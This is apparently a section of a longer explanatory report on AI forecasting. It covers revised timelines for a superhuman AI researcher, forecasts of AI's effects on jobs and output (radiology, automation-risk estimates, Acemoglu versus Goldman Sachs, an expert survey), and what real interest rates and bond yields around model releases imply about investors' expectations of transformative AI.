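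Their reasoning starts from the METR estimate. If progress runs at 1.9 times its old pace and AI causes 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI alone raises the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, a speed-up that large by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance. They then kept only the simulated futures with that speed-up, and the median date in those was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The February date deserves the least trust because it comes from rare outcomes in a model that had just failed badly, and they say they have not worked out why.

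The evidence for the speed-up is also hard to assess. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data as proprietary, and that critics question METR's independence because it relies on the company's cooperation. Naam notes that part of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. He also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, in which higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

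Other people changed their views too. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, now sees "a reasonable chance" of a catastrophe within six months. Cotra, who now works at METR, says some of the evidence naively implies extreme superintelligence within a year, but she wants far more and better evidence. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the changes but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks that some people are overreacting, and that many of the revisions were overdue because the companies had been describing the same acceleration for months.

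Most of these revisions rely on one report about one company, and the people who made them know one another, so the revisions are not independent evidence that the dates in earlier forecasts were too late. The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 has a date and a fairly clear test, but it assumes no deliberate slowdown. The people who made it are also urging companies and governments to slow development, and if that happens, the forecast will not be scored.

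## Forecasts of economic effects

Most forecasts since 2021 underestimated AI's abilities, but forecasts of how those abilities would affect jobs and output have a different record. Two predictions that predate today's chatbots show that a forecaster can be partly right about AI and still mislead people about work.

### Radiologists, and the 47% of jobs at risk

At a 2016 conference in Toronto, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the work better within five years, or ten at most. In *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes that Hinton compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has already run off a cliff but hasn't looked down.

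The economist Joshua Gans was in the audience and found Hinton's argument compelling at the time. He now separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over the reading of scans from his advice to stop training radiologists. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise, but the advice also depended on hospitals, insurers and regulators, which were outside it.

The advice turned out badly. The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, and their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* reports that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology positions that year, while vacancy rates were the highest ever. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment in radiology to grow by 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with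 3% for all occupations.

Hinton's prediction is harder to judge. American regulators have cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology, and Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* credits Hinton with foreseeing software that matches or exceeds doctors. But Gans points out that most of these models look for a single condition in a single type of image, such as nodules in a chest scan. A radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work. Hinton was therefore right about many narrow questions but too early about reading a whole scan. He has since said that he was speaking only about image analysis.

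Even perfect scan-reading software would have left radiologists much of their job, because diagnosis takes only about a third of their time. The rest goes to supervising examinations, advising other doctors and teaching. Demand also grew, partly because the population is ageing and AI tools have made scans faster and cheaper. Case loads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. The rules also favour doctors. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and a developer who retrains an approved model needs a new approval. Private insurers hesitate to cover automated diagnosis because one faulty model could harm many patients at once.

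Gans compares radiologists to the canary in a coal mine and is reassured that the job has survived, since it looked so exposed. Its survival is some evidence against quick replacement elsewhere, but few office workers are covered by a payment rule that requires a licensed human to finish the job. Most of the 700 models are also narrow image classifiers, so radiology is a weak guide to what more general systems will do.

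Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford made the other forecast in *The Future of Employment* (2013). With a group of machine-learning researchers, they judged by hand whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations. They trained a statistical model on those judgements and used it to estimate the probability that computers could take over each of 702 occupations, based on how much dexterity, creativity and social skill it requires. Occupations with a probability above 70% accounted for 47% of American jobs. When the Goldman Sachs economists Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues compared six estimates of this kind in 2023, including their own, 47% was the highest.

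In 2013, Frey and Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs might become automatable within perhaps a decade or two. They did not estimate how many employers would automate them. People often quote the figure as a prediction that those jobs would disappear. That prediction looks poor so far, because American payrolls have grown by roughly 20 million since 2013, though the second decade does not end until 2033.

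The estimate also has problems as a forecast of what machines will be able to do. It treats each occupation as a single unit, though people with the same job title do different things. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn (2016), in an OECD paper, looked at the tasks that individual workers reported and put only 9% of American jobs at high risk. Frey and Osborne also expected creative work to be automated last. Their model put the chance that a job could be automated at 94% for accountants and about 4% for writers, but fluent prose was among the first things chatbots could produce.

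### From tasks to national output

Later economists mostly dropped whole occupations and counted tasks instead. Daron Acemoglu's estimate, the best-known low one, circulated in 2024 and appeared the next year as Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. It relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, a result about how savings in one part of an economy add up:

gain in total factor productivity = share of GDP from affected tasks × average cost saving in those tasks

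Total factor productivity is output per unit of labour and capital combined. The formula multiplies the share of costs that AI affects by the percentage saved on those costs. If a business spends 5% of its budget on paperwork and AI makes paperwork 20% cheaper, the business saves 1% of its budget, however capable the AI is.

Acemoglu fills in the numbers from other people's research:

1. Tasks exposed to AI account for about 20% of the economy.
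2. Employers will find it profitable to automate about 23% of those within ten years, so the affected share is 20% × 23%, or 4.6%.
3. In early experiments, AI saved an average of about 27% of the labour cost of a task.
4. Labour makes up a little over half of the total cost, so the total saving is about 14.4%.
5. The productivity gain over ten years is 4.6% × 14.4%, or about 0.66%.

That is less than 0.07% a year. Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn, with a clear link between what a worker does and a good result. Allowing for harder tasks lowers the ten-year gain to about 0.53%. GDP rises more than productivity, by about 1.1% in his central case, because businesses also invest more.

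The 23% is the weakest number in the list. It comes from a study of computer vision, and Acemoglu applies it to language models, which are much easier to adapt to a new task. Without the 23% factor, the same formula gives 2.9%. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects more broadly that he claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but leaves out the most important channels. A faster rate of scientific discovery, for example, is not a cost saving on an existing task.

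Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses Acemoglu's two factors with different inputs. It counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities, and projects a gain of 1.5% by 2035.

Hatzius and colleagues reached a far higher figure in March 2023. They used a US government database that describes the work in more than 900 occupations, and judged that AI could perform 13 of its 39 types of work activity. They assumed that AI could handle tasks up to level 4 on the database's seven-point difficulty scale, such as working out the interest cost of financing a new building, but not level 6, such as analysing the cost of medical care at every American hospital. They excluded jobs that people do mainly outdoors or with their hands.

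On these assumptions, AI could automate a quarter of all work tasks in the United States, including 46% of those in office support and 6% of those in construction. The economists assumed that AI would replace the 7% of workers in jobs where it could do at least half of the work, and would assist another 63%. They added up the savings on labour, the higher output of workers who keep their jobs, and the output of displaced workers in new, slightly less productive jobs. Together, these would add about 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth for ten years.

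The estimate depends heavily on the assumed limit on task difficulty. If AI can do only level 2 tasks, such as skimming a short article for its main point, the boost falls to 0.3 points a year. At level 6, it rises to 2.9 points. Spreading the gains over 20 years instead of ten roughly halves the annual boost.

The central estimate amounts to an increase in GDP of about 15% over a decade, nearly 14 times Acemoglu's 1.1%. *Goldman sees significant economic upside from AI adoption* reports that the bank's economists attribute the difference to the share of work that AI automates and to the movement of workers into other jobs. The share automated does explain much of the difference. Goldman's 25% is more than five times Acemoglu's 4.6%, which leaves a factor of about two and a half for everything else. Acemoglu starts from a similar share of tasks that AI could affect, 20%, but expects employers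 to find far fewer of them worth automating than Goldman does.

The two forecasts also cover different decades. Acemoglu's covers the ten years after he wrote. Goldman's begins only when about half of businesses have adopted the technology, and in 2023 its economists thought the timing too uncertain to include the estimate in their growth forecasts. That October, they published a much smaller forecast with dates. According to Advisor Perspectives' *Goldman lifts US, global long-term growth forecasts on AI boost* (2023), AI would add 0.1 percentage points to US growth in 2027 and 0.4 in 2034. If the boost rises in a straight line between those years, it adds up to about 2% of GDP by the end of 2034. Goldman's forecast is therefore less than double Acemoglu's for the same period, and most of the well-known gap between them concerns later years.

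Other estimates fall between the two. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Aghion and Bunel that gives 0.5 to 1.3 points a year and a study by Filippucci, Gal and Schief that gives 0.25 to 0.6. The second study accounts for sectors that AI barely affects. As AI makes some things cheap, people spend a growing share of their money on things it can't make cheap, such as haircuts or nursing care, and those sectors hold back the average.

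### What five groups expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 "AI experts" (27 employees of AI companies and 25 AI policy researchers), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours on average. The researchers paid the experts and superforecasters by the hour and members of the public a flat $30 or $40.

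The participants first gave forecasts for the American economy based on everything they believed. They then gave new ones for three scenarios of what AI can do by the end of 2030:

- With slow progress, AI is a capable assistant. It can write a literature review like a good PhD student and do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- With moderate progress, it can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
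- With rapid progress, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It compresses years of research into months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

An ability counts only if AI can perform it as cheaply and reliably as people. The scenarios don't specify how quickly AI is adopted, so a participant could expect rapid progress but slow adoption. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Superforecasters were more cautious, giving slow progress 45.0% and rapid progress 12.6%.

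The table gives the median forecasts. Growth is the annual average over five years, and participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

| Group | Growth 2025–29 | With rapid progress | Growth 2045–49 | With rapid progress | Participation in 2050 | With rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
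| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Economists think moderate or rapid AI progress is more likely than not, yet they expect economic growth barely above the 2.4% of the past five years. They most often attributed the small increase to slow and uneven adoption, citing electricity, cars and personal computers as examples. Other reasons included an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. In *How fast is AI going to develop?*, the investment writer Joachim Klement interprets the moderate scenario as adding just 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to growth.

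These economists are still more optimistic than most other professional forecasters. Of the nine other forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected for the late 2020s, eight lie between 1.9% and 2.1%, and the ninth, from the White House budget office, is above 2.5%.

The forecasts for rapid progress matter most for the claim that transformative AI is underestimated. Twenty years after machines surpass people at most tasks, the median economist expects annual growth of 3.5%, below the average of about 4% from 1951 to 1973. The extra growth would make the economy of 2050 about 25% larger than in the economists' main forecast, but the rate is far below the 30% a year that Davidson examined. By a rough calculation that compares the rapid scenario with the slow one, about ten million people would have left the labour force because of AI.

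The median forecasts don't show how uncertain the economists were. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' full probability distributions for rapid AI progress, the combined forecast gave a 10% chance of growth of at least 8.4% in the late 2040s. They also found that most of the disagreement about the long run comes from different beliefs about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less of it from different beliefs about how capable AI will become.

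Few of the 4,866 experts invited completed the survey. The economists who did were younger, less often cited and more likely to be European than those invited, although weighting the answers for experience and region barely changed the growth forecasts. Only two belonged to the group of especially well-known economists. None of the forecasts has come due, so the survey can't yet show whether they are too low.

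### Revenue, output and employment so far

A few impact forecasts have reached or nearly reached their target dates. The first four rows of the table use figures from Todd's scorecard. Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate.

| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
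| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 (*AI 2027*) | $38 billion | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |
| Annualised revenue of the leading AI developers, end of 2026 (Todd) | $225 billion | Open, may prove too high |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 4% | 5.7% |
| Effect on total output and employment by now (most forecasters, including Todd) | No large effect | No large effect visible |

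Revenue grew faster than even an aggressive scenario had assumed. But two companies produced most of this growth, so it counts as one or perhaps two surprises, and Todd's own forecast was too high.

The last row is compatible with the others because $100 billion is small relative to the American economy, which produces about $30 trillion a year. Even if every customer were American, that revenue would equal about a third of one percent of the economy. Revenue measures what customers pay, and their output could rise by much more or much less than that.

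In March 2026, Goldman Sachs analysts found no link between AI and productivity across the whole economy, although they found gains of about 30% in two particular uses (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*). Tom's Guide's *AI contributed 'basically zero' to the US economy last year* reports a similar finding for growth in 2025. Much of the hardware in data centres is imported, which limits how much spending on them adds to GDP, because GDP counts only domestic production.

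American productivity has risen recently, which some people take as an early sign of AI's effects. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, a reprint from *The Economist*, offers more ordinary explanations. Tighter immigration policy removed many workers from farming and construction, where output per worker is relatively low, and so raised the average. A sharp fall in temporary employment had a similar effect.

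The same article lists three things to measure: how many people use AI, how much they use it, and how much it improves each task. Many people already use it, as 41% of American workers used generative AI at work in November 2025. The amount of use is much lower if AI assisted only 5.7% of work tasks at about that time. If each assisted task became 30% more productive, total output would be about 1.7% higher (5.7% × 30%), or roughly half a point a year since ChatGPT appeared. A gain of that size should be visible by now. The average gain per assisted task is therefore probably well below 30%, or people are not turning all the time they save into extra output.

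Firms' adoption of AI varies by industry. Axios' *AI is not to blame for labor market woes (yet)* (2025) reported 63% adoption in technology and information services, with 90% expected within three years, and named financial institutions as the second-largest adopters.

In a survey that Axios describes, 11% of companies said they were using AI to cut staff, while 47% were using it to raise productivity and revenue. Goldman expects AI to displace 6% to 7% of workers over a decade. Dario Amodei gave a much more drastic warning in 2025, that unemployment could reach 10–20% within five years, but it is too early to judge that forecast.

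### The dispute over young workers

The strongest sign that AI is affecting jobs is among people early in their careers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University reported in 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers since generative AI came into wide use. They found only limited effects on older workers and in less exposed occupations.

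Karger and colleagues summarise three studies that complicate this result. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was no steeper at firms that had adopted generative AI, as one would expect if AI were the cause. Gimbel and colleagues found that the mix of occupations had stayed broadly stable. Davis found that employment in highly exposed sectors had lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022, but wages there had not fallen. Wages would normally fall if employers simply wanted less labour.

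In the Stanford data, pay rose in jobs exposed to AI as employment fell. AI could still explain both changes if firms kept experienced people and hired fewer beginners. The Danish result is harder to reconcile with AI being the cause, although firms may hire fewer juniors because they expect to adopt AI soon.

Many economists instead attribute rising graduate unemployment to high interest rates and see claims of AI-driven layoffs as cover for mismanagement, according to a *New York Times* report cited in *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, 2026). Interest rates rose in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and software companies had hired heavily just before, so timing alone can't distinguish between the explanations. If the gap kept widening long after rates rose, it would be somewhat easier to attribute to AI. It is too early to tell whether the decline is the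 start of large job losses or a false alarm.

### Delay, as with electric motors

AI's abilities have grown much faster than its measurable effects. The optimistic explanation, one of two main ones, is that big gains are coming but take time.

The economic historian Paul David gave the standard example of a delayed productivity gain in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). American factories had access to electric power from the 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors supplied only about 5% of their mechanical power, and the large rise in productivity came in the 1920s. Old factories had one steam engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. At first, owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel. The bigger gain came when each machine got its own motor. Machines could then stand in the order of the work instead of along a shaft,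 buildings could be lighter and single-story, and a fault no longer stopped the whole plant. This required new factories, and owners had little reason to build them while the old ones still worked.

Economists at Goldman Sachs find a similar lag for personal computers. In both cases the boom began about 20 years after the invention, when roughly half of American businesses had adopted it, and raised annual productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points. They estimate an increase of the same size for AI. Two cases are weak evidence for a general rule, and both come from the general-purpose technologies that eventually raised productivity.

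Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson add in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) that the statistics may exaggerate such a lag. Firms have to reorganise and retrain before they benefit from a new technology, and national accounts mostly don't count this effort as investment. If a firm whose 100 workers make 100 units a day assigns ten of them to redesign its processes around AI, output falls to 90. Measured productivity drops by 10%, although the ten people are building something valuable. When the redesign is finished and all 100 workers together make 115 units a day, measured productivity jumps. This jump overstates the gain, because the statistics never counted the work on the redesign as an investment. Plotted over time, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like a letter J.

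In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Martin Baily, David Byrne, Aidan Kane and Paul Soto (2025) compare generative AI with the light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope. The light bulb raised productivity growth only until everyone had one. The dynamo kept prompting further inventions, and the microscope improved research itself. They conclude that generative AI has features of both the dynamo and the microscope, and expect it to have a noteworthy effect on productivity, though the timing is uncertain. Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs similarly says in *AI is showing very positive signs of boosting GDP* that he doesn't expect a big effect until firms use AI much more in their regular work.

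### Lasting limits on adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are less inclined to expect a surge. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption by people and organisations. Methods can improve very fast while adoption stays slow, because organisations learn by trying things out and can't learn faster than results come in. For example, a hospital that wants to know whether a model improves care has to wait to see whether patients recover.

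The two also argue that the risk of mistakes limits how fast AI can be adopted. Where mistakes can do serious harm, as in medicine, employers and regulators want evidence of reliability, which a high average benchmark score does not provide. They expect that as AI takes over tasks, more human work will consist of specifying what AI should do and checking it. Radiology fits this description well.

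Narayanan and Kapoor also count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, and they expect AI to change the economy substantially over several decades. Both explanations predict what has happened so far, but they differ about what comes next. If the main obstacle is reorganisation, it should ease once enough firms have worked out how to use AI, and better models might help them do so. If the obstacle is accountability, regulation and slow feedback, better models will often run into the same limits, and the gains will arrive gradually over a long period.

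The fast growth in revenue counts against a strong version of the second explanation, because many customers did not wait decades to pay for AI. But a subscription is easy to buy, and Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a firm can pay for AI without changing how it operates.

### Data that would separate the explanations

If generative AI took as long to boost national output as electric motors and personal computers did, the boom would not begin until the early 2040s. Weak output figures over the next few years would therefore not refute the view that the gains are delayed. Data on individual firms and occupations could be informative much earlier.

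| What to measure | If the gains are delayed | If the limits last |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity of early adopters | Rises with each year since adoption, most at firms that reorganised | Rises once and then levels off |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | Keeps climbing among existing users | Stalls while the number of users grows |
| Time that AI saves | Goes into more output | Goes largely into checking AI's work |
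| Time from a new ability to routine use | Shrinks as firms gain experience | Stays long, especially where mistakes are costly |

The first row is the most useful because it compares firms within one economy, which removes most of the influence of interest rates and immigration. But well-run firms tend to adopt AI early and would probably have grown faster anyway, so researchers would have to follow the same firms from before they adopted it. They would also need to record spending on retraining and redesign, which is the investment missing from the accounts according to the J-curve theory.

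Changes in rules offer another test. If Medicare began to pay for scans that no doctor had read, and hospitals then quickly automated the reading of routine scans, the rule had been the obstacle. If hospitals kept their radiologists on the same work, the more likely obstacle would be the software's reliability or the radiologists' other duties.

People who expect AI's economic effects to be delayed also need to say when those effects will appear. Goldman forecasts a specific boost to growth of 0.1 points in 2027, but economists routinely revise growth figures by more than that, so the boost would be too small to detect. The 0.4-point boost it forecasts for 2034 would be easier to detect, especially if early adopters were by then clearly outperforming similar firms that waited.

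## What interest rates say about expected AI growth

People who lend for thirty years lose money if their growth forecasts are wrong, unlike economists who answer a survey. The interest lenders ask for depends partly on how rich they expect to be when they are repaid. In a January 2023 essay, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used interest rates to infer what investors expect from AI. They concluded that investors did not think transformative AI was likely in the next 30 to 50 years, so either it was unlikely to come that soon or investors were badly wrong.

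### Why people who expect riches save less

People who expect AI to make them far richer next year, or to kill everyone, have little reason to save this year. With either expectation, fewer people want to lend and more want to borrow, so the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) has to rise until enough people are willing to lend. Share prices are harder to interpret, because extinction would make shares worthless while fast growth might raise their price.

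Economists summarise this in the Ramsey rule:

r = d + c·g

In the equation r = d + cg, r is the real interest rate, d is impatience (including the risk of death), c is how much people dislike uneven consumption, and g is the growth rate of consumption. If d is 1%, c is 1 and growth is 2%, the real rate is 3%. At 30% growth, it would be 31%. The yield on a long bond depends on average growth over the bond's life. If growth is 2% for ten years and 10% for the next twenty, it averages 7.3%, and the yield on a 30-year bond is about 8.3%.

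Real rates in the data Chow and colleagues collected never exceeded 5%. The 30-year real rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and the British government sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4% in 2021.

Their evidence for the rule comes from ordinary times. In the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher real rates tended to precede faster growth. The academic version of the essay, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), adds surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries and finds that real rates rise when expected growth does. The evidence for extinction is only indirect. People in Malawi saved more when a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives.

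Expected growth was not close to 10% in any of these countries, so applying the rule to transformative AI means extrapolating a long way. The size of c is also uncertain. Economists commonly use values from 0.5 to 5, which at 10% growth give real rates from 6% to 51%.

### What a 20% chance does to the yield

The calculation so far assumes that everyone knows fast growth is coming. If investors instead see a 20% chance of the fast path above and an 80% chance that growth stays at 2%, the yield is about 3.6%. This is lower than the weighted average of the two yields, about 4.1%, because investors average what the bond is worth on each path.

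When c is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich. After thirty years, people are about 1.8 times as rich on the slow path and nine times as rich on the fast one. A bond that pays an inflation-adjusted $100 then is therefore worth $40.66 today if the slow path is certain and $8.21 if the fast one is. With a 20% chance of the fast path, it is worth 0.8 × $40.66 + 0.2 × $8.21, or $34.17, which corresponds to a yield of 3.6%. The slow path dominates the average because people would need the money more on that path. The last column of the table replaces the fast path with human extinction within the thirty years.

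| Chance of the fast path | Price today of $100 in 30 years | 30-year yield | Yield if the danger is extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $40.66 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | $37.41 | 3.3% | 3.4% |
| 20% | $34.17 | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| 50% | $24.43 | 4.7% | 5.3% |
| 100% | $8.21 | 8.3% | None (bond worthless) |

The yields in the extinction column are also the highest that an equally likely growth boom could produce. However fast the economy grows, the bond can't be worth less than zero, so a 20% chance of a boom can't raise the 30-year yield above about 3.7%.

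The model Chow and colleagues used has the same property. It assumes that each year there is some chance that AI either starts 30% growth or kills everyone. A 10% chance of this by 2043 raises the 30-year rate by 0.5 percentage points, and a 20% chance raises it by 1.1 points. The 1.1-point figure is higher than the one in the table because the chance keeps growing after 2043, to roughly 30% by the end of the thirty years. A 50% chance within ten years would add 6.5 points, and a 50% chance within five years would add 13.

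Low yields are therefore fairly good evidence that investors in 2023 did not think transformative AI was as likely as not within a decade, but they don't help much in determining whether investors put the chance at 2% or 15%. Even with no AI, the model predicts a real rate of 2.8%, 1.2 percentage points above the actual rate. Chow and colleagues reply that simple models are known to get the level wrong, and that the change in the rate is more informative. But measuring the change due to AI requires knowing what the rate would have been without it.

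### The rise since 2022

Yields have risen. In an interview on 31 March 2026, Halperin said the 30-year real rate was 2.75% that day, the highest in 20 to 25 years (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). In the two-path example, a rise of that size would mean the chance of the fast path had gone from zero to about 37%.

Halperin thinks interest rates probably rose from their very low pandemic levels because of monetary policy and the fight against inflation, not because of expected AI growth. Technology companies are also borrowing heavily to build data centres, which pushes rates up whether or not the data centres turn out to be profitable. He still thinks present rates rule out growth of 30% any time soon, but concedes that growth of 5%, which would be very high by recent standards, would be hard to detect in them.

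### What yields do when new models come out

One way to separate AI's effect on interest rates from other influences is to look at the days around AI news. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) does this for US government bonds. Its July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

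Yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall typically began two or three weeks before the release, perhaps because outside testers often get early access. The Ramsey rule implies that yields would have risen if the releases had made investors expect faster growth.

Many other things moved bond markets in those years. To see how often chance would produce such a pattern, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates from the same calendar years. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, the probability of a result this extreme was about 4% for a window of 15 trading days on either side of the release. For 30 days on either side it was 13%, so the evidence that the fall lasts is weaker. A second test, which makes no assumption about how the companies time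 their releases, gave 8% and 15%. More than half of the release dates fall in 2025, and their windows overlap substantially.

The result is clearer when the releases are divided by how forecasts changed. For 17 releases, the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system moved earlier around the release date, and for 13 it moved later. The fall in yields was concentrated in the first group, where such a result had a less than 1% probability of occurring by chance in the shorter window. But yields did not rise after the disappointing releases. The two economists suspect that even those releases conveyed some good news about AI, since forecasters hardly ever lowered the chance they gave to human-level AI by 2040 in response.

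In the simplest economic model, each release lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or 1.5 points over all 30 releases. Alternatively, each release lowered the yearly chance investors saw of an extreme outcome, either extinction or an abundance so complete that money stops mattering. It is hard to see why good news about AI would make investors expect a poorer future or a less extreme one.

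An earlier version of the study, which covered only releases from 2023 and 2024, presented its results this way. The economics blog Marginal Revolution posted the abstract and answered the question in the title with "No" (Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025)). In the 2026 version, Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors do take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, because news about AI moves the prices of bonds with no direct connection to AI. The direction of the effect is the same in both versions, but the interpretation changed. The effect is decent evidence that bond investors pay attention to AI, but it doesn't show that they expect a boom.

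Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields instead rose after releases of open models, which anyone can download. The total effect of AI news may therefore be smaller than the four companies' releases suggest.

Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, asked whether AI news could explain the higher rates of the 2020s. They studied the neutral rate, the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary shocks have passed, which has risen by about one percentage point since 2020. It fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in the three-day windows around AI releases. News about government deficits explained about a fifth of the rise, and Federal Reserve meetings explained none of it, so they call the rise a puzzle. They take their AI dates from this same line of research, so their result is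 not a fully independent confirmation.

Federal Reserve officials disagree about whether AI will push interest rates up or down. Governor Michael Barr modestly raised his estimate of the neutral rate because of higher productivity. Chair Kevin Warsh expects AI to hold down costs and inflation, which would let the Fed keep rates lower.

### Who gets the gains, and other forces

Bond yields could also stay low if investors expect an AI boom that benefits few people. Chow and colleagues foresaw this objection and replied that the wealthy have more influence on market prices, so if a small elite expected to become very rich, its wish to spend early would still push rates up. They also doubted that the whole economy could grow at 30% a year without benefiting most people.

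A later model by the economist Caleb Maresca casts doubt on this reply. According to its abstract, in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI automates most human labour and growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero. AI shifts wealth towards people who own shares and other risky assets. The people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds gain little or lose income, so they expect to be poorer and save more. This is one model with one set of assumptions, but it shows that yields can be low even when investors expect growth several times today's rate.

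Uncertainty also lowers rates, because people save as a precaution. In a common version of the Ramsey rule, the real rate is

r = d + c·g − ½·c²·v

where v is the variance of growth. With c at 1, widening the standard deviation of yearly growth from 2 to 10 percentage points takes about half a point off the rate. With c at 2, it takes off nearly two points. A disaster that left people alive but poor would also be a reason to save, so fear of AI can push rates either way, depending on what people fear. For the model releases, however, Andrews and Farboodi estimate that uncertainty about consumption played very little part.

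In *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, the asset manager PIMCO attributes about half of the fall in long-term yields around AI model releases to a smaller term premium, the extra return investors want for holding long bonds. Other economists suggest that AI growth would improve the US government's finances and so make its debt safer. If so, insurance against a US default should have become cheaper around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi find no clear sign that it did.

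Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that "economic growth" is not really one thing. The Ramsey rule assumes that an extra dollar means less to people once they are rich. If AI led to goods that nobody can buy today, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life, people might still want to save for them, and rates need not rise. Chow and colleagues accept this exception, but point out that fear of extinction would still raise rates.

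### If the traders are wrong

One reason Chow and colleagues give for trusting markets is that traders sometimes work out what governments are trying to hide. After the announcement of hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, shares in lithium producers rose by 461%, although nobody had revealed that the bombs used lithium. But some people already knew about the lithium, whereas nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, and bond traders have never had to price anything like it.

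If markets were wrong in 2023, investors could have profited by betting that interest rates would rise. Chow and colleagues estimated that about $1 trillion was at stake in US government bonds alone, and reported that Paul Christiano had bet against 30-year bonds. Such bets normally correct a wrong price, but this one could take decades to pay off, rates might fall first, and it would pay nothing if AI killed everyone before rates rose.

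So far the bet would have paid off. A typical fund of long inflation-protected bonds loses roughly 23% of its price, before counting interest, when real rates rise from 1.6% to 2.75%. But if Halperin is right about monetary policy, the bet paid off for a reason unrelated to AI.

This is a case of what economists call the joint hypothesis problem, which Eugene Fama described in 1970. To test whether a price is right, one needs a theory of what the price should be, so a surprising price can mean that the market is wrong or that the theory is. Low real yields fit at least three situations:

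- Investors don't expect transformative AI, and they are right. This would count against transformative AI coming soon, and the 2023 paper *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* uses low rates as evidence in this way.
- Investors don't expect it, and they are wrong. This would support the underestimation claim, and it would be a striking example because so much money is involved.
- Investors give it a substantial chance, but unequal gains, caution or some other force keeps yields down. Yields would then reveal little about whether anyone underrates AI.

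Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition*, infer from technology companies' huge spending that expected growth is high, though very uncertain. The companies that build AI may be more optimistic than the people who buy government bonds, and their spending can't show which group is right.

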